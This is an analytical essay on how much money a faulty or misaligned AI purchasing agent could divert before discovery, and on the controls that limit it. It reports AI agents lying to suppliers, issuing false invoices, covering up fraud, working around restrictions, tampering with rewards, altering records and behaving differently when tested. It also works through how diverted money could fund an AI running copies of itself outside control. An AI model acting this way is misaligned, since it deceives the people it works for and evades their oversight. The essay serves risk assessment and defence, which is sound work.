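The model fits the real cases reasonably well, though they include more very short and very long frauds than it predicts, probably because some frauds are much easier to find than others. If the frauds in the last row lasted seven and a half years on average, the mean for all cases would be about 19 months, close to the model's 17.

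The result is very sensitive to the inputs:

| Share of the $18 million misdirected | Median of 3 months | Median of 12 months | Median of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% ($1,500 a month) | $6,500 | $26,000 | $52,000 |
| 1% ($15,000 a month) | $65,000 | $260,000 | $519,000 |
| 5% ($75,000 a month) | $325,000 | $1.3 million | $2.6 million |

### A small firm and a very large one

Small firms have fewer controls. ACFE found that managers regularly reviewed accounts and transactions at 41% of victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees, compared with 79% of larger ones. For automated monitoring of data, the figures were 17% and 58%.

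The next table therefore uses a median of 18 months for the small firm, which is ACFE's figure for organisations without regular management review. The very large firm gets 9 months, the figure for organisations that monitor their data. Small payments make up 10% of the small firm's spending and 3% of the other two firms' spending. All three firms earn a 10% profit margin and lose 1% of their small payments.

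| | Small firm | Example company | Very large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 million | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Small payments in a year | $600,000 | $18 million | $1.8 billion |
| Misdirected each month | $500 | $15,000 | $1.5 million |
| Median time to discovery | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Expected total | $13,000 | $260,000 | $19.5 million |
| Clearly trivial threshold | $2,500 | $250,000 | $25 million |

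The small firm's loss could be much lower if the owner reads every bank statement. It would be about $700 if the median time to detection were one month.

The $19.5 million figure for the very large firm is far larger than a typical theft by an employee. In ACFE's study, the median loss was $145,000 at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, and between $100,000 and $110,000 in each group of smaller ones. Thefts by employees hardly grow with the size of the employer, presumably because one person can reach only a few accounts. The $19.5 million is based on the assumption that a single system, or many copies of it with the same fault, can reach all of the firm's small payments.

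### Weaknesses of the estimate

The auditor's thresholds have almost no effect on whether the loss is noticed. If the agent misdirected $300,000 a year instead of $180,000, the loss would exceed the clearly trivial threshold, but the chance that a sample of 111 payments included a bad one would rise only from 3.3% to 5.4%. ACFE's cases from large organisations show that losses below the threshold are discovered too.

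The 12-month median is a weaker basis because it covers only frauds that were committed by people and eventually found. If half of all misdirected spending were of a kind that nobody would ever notice, and the company replaced its purchasing agent every three years, each unnoticed case would cost $540,000.

Using the 7-month median for frauds that automated monitoring caught in the formula would also be a mistake, because it does not show how long monitoring would take to find the ones it missed.

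How much a system could misdirect depends most on how much money it can reach. An agent with a budget of $2,000 a month cannot misdirect $15,000 a month, however poor the checks are. Some agents already have much wider authority. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

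### What changes with software

Software is easier to supervise than an employee in several ways. A company can keep a complete log of every order an agent places and the information the agent had at the time. Other software can then check each order against contracts and receipts for a few cents. An agent also has no debts and no pay to supplement, so it lacks the most common human motive for theft.

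Other differences make software riskier. The example company's small payments total about $72,000 every working day. If an agent misdirected all of them for one day, the company would lose as much as it would in nearly five months at the slower rate, and the agent would finish before any monthly check.

Paperwork may also be less useful as evidence when an agent writes it. In ACFE's study, only 11% of frauds involved no attempt at concealment, and 39% involved invented paper documents. People make mistakes when they invent documents, but an agent that writes the request, the order and the record of receipt will usually make them agree, even if the purchase was unwise.

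Tips are the largest uncertainty. If nobody sent tips about software and suppliers raised no queries, the median time to detection under the first table's remaining checks would be about 21 months, and the expected total would rise from $260,000 to about $450,000. A company that replaces its accounts staff with agents also loses the colleagues who might have reported a problem, and it should not assume that other agents will report one. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tests agents whose company's interests conflict with the law. It describes agents covering up fraud on the company's behalf and concludes that their training has a gap.

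### Experiments with shops and vending machines

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic concluded that Claudius made too many mistakes in the first phase to run the shop successfully. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

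Newer models and better tools largely ended the weekly losses in the second phase, but Claudius still exceeded its authority. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no power to hire anyone. Claudius could never pay for anything itself and had to check with a person before each purchase, so the experiment provides little evidence about what an unsupervised buyer would do.

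Anthropic also tried putting a second AI agent in charge of Claudius. This "CEO" cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that both agents used the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them worked better, and its quotes became more realistic.

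Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, also tests models in a simulated vending business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that every model failed in some runs, for instance after misreading a delivery schedule. The paper also uses the test to measure whether models can acquire capital, which an AI would need in many hypothetical dangerous scenarios.

In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. Some suppliers try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra's average final balance was $15,515, far above what the 2025 models could manage in real shops or simulated ones. Three other models also did well but behaved badly, as Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes:

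| Model | Average final balance | Example of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods that a supplier had not charged for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Cut the prices it had really paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its last one had charged those |

All of this deception served the business the model was running. The model's instructions defined the final bank balance as the only measure of success, and the lies tended to increase that balance. The lies could expose a company to lawsuits, but they did not take money from it.

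Lying seems to be common when AI agents trade with each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing agents as misaligned. Most of these emails made false factual claims, and more capable models were no less likely to send them. A company that checks a purchase by asking the agent what the supplier quoted would be relying on weak evidence.

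### Experiments with real money

In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, each with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card (Faisal, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, 2026). All 15 lost money. The losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totaled $2,742, or 18% of the capital, in just over three days.

The agents had permission to spend the money, and much of it went on advertisements that brought in few customers, but a company could easily mistake losses like these for misdirected funds. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, partly because it did very little. It asked for human help 21 times. Gemini 4 Neon was dishonest in a small way, twice entering an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, which Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do.

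An earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), had a more serious result. Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all immediately. The total was 41 times the agent's budget, so limiting what an agent can spend does not limit what it can wrongly demand from other people.

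The seven agents spent about $360 on real transactions, but running the models cost about $2,800. The model costs do not go through a payment card, so a company that monitors only card spending would miss most of what an agent costs.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) measures payment decisions more directly. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Models differed widely on the 26 tasks where a seller tried to cheat the agent. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, and the related GPT-6 Luna passed two. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times.

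The best of these results are good, but 80 tasks are too few to show that the loss rate is low. A model that makes no errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of up to about 3.7%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 tasks without an error.

Models may also behave better in tests than at work. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Claude Fable 5.2 finished only 12th on Vending-Bench 2, suspected throughout that it was in a test, and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which the same model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. peralice calls the findings tentative,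 but they give companies a reason to check an agent's real payments as well as its test results.

### Telling mistakes from diversion

In these experiments, agents made honest mistakes and bad investments, and lied on the business's behalf. No agent was reported to have quietly moved its principal's money to a purpose of its own. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the experiments mostly measured profit or resistance to scams, and few of the agents had much money to divert.

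A company that finds a wrong payment by an agent can apply a rule that Andon Labs uses to tell lies from mistakes. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The company can check the log of the purchase for the same evidence, and should investigate further if the agent had the correct price but paid a different one.

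The pattern across many payments may be more informative than any single payment. Honest errors should be scattered among suppliers, and some should be in the company's favour. If 100 errors all benefit the same supplier, the company should suspect either a diversion or a supplier that has learned to manipulate the agent.

### Measures that lower the ceiling

The next table starts from the $260,000 estimate and adds one measure at a time to the existing checks. The assumptions are again illustrative.

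| Measure | Assumed effect | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 a month, median of 12 months | $260,000 |
| List of approved payees | Blocks half of the misdirected money | $130,000 |
| Independent reconciliation | Halves the time to discovery | $130,000 |
| Cap on purchases that no employee requested | Limits misdirected money to $5,000 a month | $87,000 |
| Random review of 1% of small payments | Reviewer recognises half of the bad ones | $27,000 |
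| Random review of 5% of small payments | Reviewer recognises half of the bad ones | $5,900 |

Random review works so well because it does not depend on time. If a reviewer examines 1% of the payments and recognises half of the bad ones, each bad payment has a 1-in-200 chance of exposing the problem. The agent would therefore make 200 bad payments on average before the review caught one, which at $150 each is $30,000. This is true whether the 200 payments take two months or two days, as long as the reviews keep up with the payments. (The other checks reduce the figure slightly, to $27,000.)

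The 1% review would cost the example company about $12,000 a year, at $10 per payment reviewed. It reduces the expected loss from one faulty agent by $233,000, so it is worth having if the chance of such a fault is more than about 5% a year. Reviewing 5% of payments instead would cost another $48,000 a year and save only about $21,000 more per fault, which is hard to justify unless faults are frequent.

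The benefit depends on how many bad payments the reviewer recognises. If it were only one in 20, the expected total would be about $139,000. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the purchasing agent could easily be that poor, as Anthropic's experience with its AI manager suggests. A person or a different model would be a better choice, particularly with evidence from outside the agent's records, such as proof of delivery. Simple checks also help. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, 112 of 141 successful scams were repeat charges or prices above the seller's list, which a buyer can detect by looking at past receipts and the listed price.

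Once a company has random review, adding a cap reduces the expected loss only from $27,000 to about $22,000, because an agent that spends more slowly also takes longer to catch. The cap is still essential, because reviewers may look at payments only once a month and a fast agent could spend $1.5 million before the first review. A daily limit of $1,000 would hold that month's loss to about $21,000. *APEX* (2026), a design for a system that lets agents pay for online services, likewise uses request limits and a daily budget as its main control.

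Caps on each payment are a poor substitute for a limit on total spending. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payment systems for agents, points out that Mastercard's system for AI agents authorises every purchase separately, which makes it ill-suited to frequent small payments. Companies may respond by approving larger batches in advance, which is reasonable if each batch has a total limit. That limit should also cover the cost of running the agent, which was the larger expense in Bottleneck Labs' test.

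A list of approved payees helps most against invented suppliers, but it does not stop an agent from buying too much from a real one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) adds that a correctly authorised payment can still go to the wrong recipient or pay for a service that never arrives. This is another reason for independent reconciliation.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* also warns that a model update can change the risk even if the payment rules stay the same. An error rate that the company measured in March may be wrong by June. The example company could raise its random review from 1% to 5% for a month after every update, which would cost about $4,000 each time.

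## Whether such sums would matter to a misaligned AI

A purchasing agent that misdirected $15,000 a month would cost the example company about $260,000 on average before anyone noticed. The agent might gain nothing, because money lost through duplicate orders and wrong prices would go to suppliers. It would be more worrying if the agent took the money because it had a use for it.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with an AI's objectives. A misaligned AI competently does something its designers did not want, which Carlsmith describes as "more like an employee stealing money from the company". An AI that tries to make money on shares but misjudges the market has failed without being misaligned.

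A misaligned AI might not want money. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. That could do serious harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain anything. Similarly, an AI purchasing agent whose training rewarded fast delivery might always choose the fastest supplier, whatever the price, and waste the company's money without keeping any.

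### Why an AI might want money

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, an idea called instrumental convergence. One of these intermediate goals is acquiring resources, because an agent with more resources can better achieve its final goals (summarised in the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, 2018). An AI that wants to cure a disease and an AI that wants to win at chess could both use more computing power, and money buys computing power.

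Carlsmith cites an example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded them only for hiding or finding, but both teams learned to take control of the room's blocks and ramps because these helped them win.

Critics accept that resources are useful but doubt that this shows an AI would pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's claim that certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals from his further claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI could similarly have values that keep it from taking money it could use.

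Thorstad mainly argues against a third, much stronger claim, that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Padding a few invoices requires far less ruthlessness. Many people who would never seek that kind of power have cheated on an expense claim, so Thorstad's objection is weaker against small diversions than against an AI takeover. But it does show that an agent with a use for money won't necessarily steal it.

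Other critics question how much the argument can predict. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that agents with randomly chosen desires would have only a bias towards particular choices. *The Veto Variable* itself builds on instrumental convergence, but it concedes that knowing the direction of a motive without its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction". In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea but thinks it may have limited predictive use, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, so on this view it predicts less about a purchasing agent with a $500 limit.

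### The case as four premises

Diversion would matter to an AI as a source of money only if four things were true:

1. The AI wants resources beyond those its principal has given it.
2. Diverting its principal's money is its best way to get them.
3. It can keep the money, or spend it on something it can use.
4. The sum is large enough to change what it can do.

If each premise had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be one in sixteen. The real chances are unknown, but a skeptic needs to refute only one premise. The fourth is the easiest to test because it depends mostly on prices.

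### What $260,000 buys

Leading AI models run on specialised chips called accelerators, which anyone can rent by the hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives rental prices for four Nvidia chips on 28 November 2026. The table applies these prices to a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This size is only a plausible guess, because developers rarely publish the size of their leading models. At one byte per parameter, the model would need 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and servers usually hold eight chips, so the model would need two H100 servers. The newer chips have more memory, so one server would be enough.

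| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Chip-hours for $260,000 | Chips to run the model | How long the money would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | 88,100 | 16 | 7.5 months |
| H200 | $6.88 | 37,800 | 8 | 6.5 months |
| B200 | $9.52 | 27,300 | 8 | 4.7 months |
| B300 | $10.85 | 24,000 | 8 | 4.1 months |

The newer chips also do more work per hour, so the H100 is not necessarily the best value.

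Reported rental prices vary by source. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but was advertised at $3.53. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists a version of the H200 at $3.62 on one marketplace that month, about half the late-November price in the table. Differences of this size could double the running time or shorten it by a few weeks.

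Training a leading model costs far more than running one. Suppose a developer used 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Renting them at $2.95 an hour each would cost about $637 million, and the $260,000 the agent had diverted would pay for the first 53 minutes. Even a training run a hundred times smaller would cost about 25 times what the agent had diverted.

If spent on human work at an assumed $25 an hour, the money would buy 10,400 hours, or about five people working full-time for a year. At $100 an hour, which may be closer to a skilled specialist's rate, it would buy 2,600 hours. A few hours of human help could be more useful to an AI than the same money spent on chips, because a person can sign a contract or go to an office.

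The next table compares the example company with the very large firm from the earlier estimates. It also shows what the example company would lose if it reviewed a random 1% of its small payments.

| | Example company with 1% random review | Example company | Very large firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total misdirected | $27,000 | $260,000 | $19.5 million |
| H100-hours | 9,150 | 88,100 | 6.6 million |
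| One copy of the model could run for | 24 days | 7.5 months | 47 years |
| Share of the $637 million training run | 0.004% | 0.04% | 3% |
| Human work at $25 an hour | 1,080 hours | 10,400 hours | 780,000 hours |

Only the last column comes near the scale of an AI developer's spending. Carlsmith treats misaligned power-seeking as high-impact if it does about $1 trillion of damage, which is almost four million times $260,000.

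These figures probably overstate what the AI would gain. The $260,000 is the company's loss, and an agent that paid an accomplice or bought goods to resell would keep only part of it. The money would also arrive slowly. At $15,000 a month, the agent could afford to run about seven H100s continuously, fewer than half of the 16 the model needs. It would have to save up, and savings are easier for investigators to find and freeze than money already spent.

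If copies of an agent acted alike at 1,000 companies of this size, the companies would lose $260 million in total. But this assumes that every copy has the same aim, that the copies can pool the money, and that no company warns the others after discovering the problem.

### A first foothold

A small sum could still matter if the AI used it to start an operation that paid for itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considered in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) whether AIs could run copies of themselves outside their developers' control, earn money and buy more computing power. It found no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale.

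At the prices above, running one copy of such an AI on 16 H100s would cost about $34,500 a month. $260,000 would keep it running for 7.5 months if it earned nothing, or 15 months if it earned half its costs. If it earned 10% more than its costs each month and spent the surplus on more copies that did equally well, its money would double about every seven months. Even at that rate, it would take almost seven years to reach the $637 million for the training run.

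The amount diverted therefore matters less than whether the copy can earn more than it costs to run. If it can, it would need only the first month's rent, which the faulty agent would divert in about ten weeks. Otherwise, a larger sum would only delay the point at which it runs out of money. The second case seems more realistic at present, since AI agents ran 15 real businesses in a recent experiment and all 15 lost money within days. But models are improving quickly, and a company would be unwise to rely on such losses for long.

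Money also doesn't give an AI access to its own weights, the parameters needed to run a copy. If the agent uses a model that its developer keeps private, the weights are on the developer's servers and the example company can't buy them. The AI would have to steal them, which would be a much more serious security failure than the missing money. If the agent uses an open model, anyone can download the weights for free, and the rent could be the main obstacle.

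Companies that rent out chips could make this harder by checking who their customers are and what they run. That would probably not stop every small customer, because renting a single server is ordinary, but a larger operation would be easier to notice and shut down. The foothold argument is therefore most convincing for the first few copies.

A company can use these figures as a rough guide when setting limits. If it randomly reviews 5% of small payments, the expected total falls to $5,900, enough to run one copy for about five days.

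### Whether diversion is worth the risk

The second premise, that diversion is the AI's best source of money, looks doubtful. An AI that could hide false payments for more than a year could probably also do work that people would pay for. It would still need an account to receive the money and somebody willing to deal with it, but it would not need to deceive a company that can inspect all its records. An AI without scruples might also make more by defrauding strangers, as in the $10 million card fraud described earlier.

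Discovery would also cost the AI its position. Suppose that continuing to work honestly at the company is worth *V* dollars to the agent's goals, and that stealing $15,000 a month brings a chance of discovery of about 5.8% a month. Stealing is worthwhile only if

$15,000 > 0.058 × *V*

or if *V* is less than about $260,000. (This equals the expected total because both are the monthly sum divided by the monthly chance of discovery.) An agent that valued its position more highly would do better to stay honest, at least for now. With a random review of 1% of payments, stealing would pay only if the agent valued its position at less than about $27,000. Random reviews could therefore deter an agent as well as catch it, provided that it knows about them and weighs the consequences.

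Honesty can also be useful to a misaligned AI. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that an agent might want to become one that always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. An AI with ambitious long-term plans would have particular reason to protect its reputation, since its developer might respond to one theft by retraining or withdrawing every copy.

If a misaligned AI would wait for a better opportunity before stealing anything, a clean record of handling small payments is weak evidence that it is aligned. But an AI would wait only if it planned ahead, and a less capable or more reckless one might take money even when it had little to gain.

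The third premise, that the AI can keep or use the money, depends on what the AI buys. Banks check their customers' identity, and an AI cannot legally own an account. The agent could avoid this by buying computing power directly with the company's card. But the company would then be the customer, and could cancel the service as soon as somebody questioned the bill. Human thieves have an advantage here, since more than half of the organisations in ACFE's study recovered nothing.

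### What recent evidence shows about motive

The first premise is that the AI wants resources of its own. Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe models that exceeded their authority, but mostly to complete a task that somebody had given them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes the behaviour closest to an ordinary control failure. It sorts the behaviour into four categories, including working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

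A model that avoids a fee to finish a task gains nothing for itself. But the same persistence could lead it to get around an approval limit. For example, an agent with a $500 limit that needs a $900 part could split the order or describe the part as two items.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), an earlier account, gives a similar explanation for more serious incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. It attributes them to Anthropic's own security failures and two problems with the models: they may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Android Authority reports that a model tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number during one of these tests. This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a model seeking funds, and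 the money was for its assigned task.

To study where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model in 80 environments where it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, discussing a METR report on AIs that might run outside their developers' control, gives a related reason why a model might take extra computing power. He says training rewards a model for persuading people that it has solved a problem, by whatever means it can find.

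These results support a limited version of the first premise. An AI may seek resources if they would help it complete a task or get a higher score, without wanting to own anything in the long run. The results also weaken Thorstad's argument that language models understand morality well enough to avoid such mistakes. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But giving the right answer in a conversation is much easier than acting on it during a long and frustrating task.

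Some models seem to act on aims that nobody gave them. Case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe models that disobey a user's instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human colleague. None of these cases is about money, but the methods include altering records, which would matter a great deal to a company that relies on its agents' paperwork.

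None of these accounts describes a deployed model diverting its principal's money for its own ends. That is reassuring, but less so than the size of the searches might imply. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. The scan targeted serious security incidents, so it could easily have missed an agent that had permission to spend and bought the wrong thing.

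Developers' own risk assessments do not settle the question either. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic argued the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. That argument concerned actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. A model could pose little risk of that kind and still overspend a client's budget, and newer models may behave differently. Companies that find such payments may also record them as errors and never report them.

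### What a small diversion reveals

On a third view, the amount hardly matters, because a diversion is important mainly for what it reveals about the AI. If an agent deliberately sends $150 to a payee it chose itself, the company has learned that the agent will act against its instructions when it has the chance. Similar reasoning applies to people under SAB 99, where a small misstatement can be material because of what it hides.

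Such a diversion is hard to tell from an error. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, ten of which pursue aims of their own. Half of those ten make a series of wrong payments that all favour one payee. About 1% of the other 990, or roughly ten agents, do the same because of a software fault or a supplier that has learned to manipulate them. About 15 agents then show the pattern, and five of them are misaligned. Finding the pattern raises the chance that an agent is misaligned from 1% to about a third, whether the payments total $1,500 or $150,000.

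A one-in-three chance justifies much more than correcting the payments, even though it is not proof. The same model may be writing software or managing security at other companies, where it could do far more damage than it could as a purchasing agent. In Carlsmith's terms, a model is practically aligned if it does not misbehave in any situation it actually meets, and fully aligned if it would not misbehave in any physically possible one. A deliberate diversion shows that the model is not even practically aligned. Years of correct payments would show only that it had behaved well in the situations it had met so far.

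This third view, that a small diversion is valuable as evidence, seems the most useful for a company of the example's size because it doesn't rely on the assumptions behind the other two. The argument that the money could give an AI a foothold depends on abilities that agents have yet to show, and the argument that diversion is a poor source of money depends on an AI weighing risks sensibly. A company that suspects a diversion should suspend the agent's authority to spend, preserve its logs before anyone updates the model, and tell the developer, even if the missing money would not cover the cost of the investigation.
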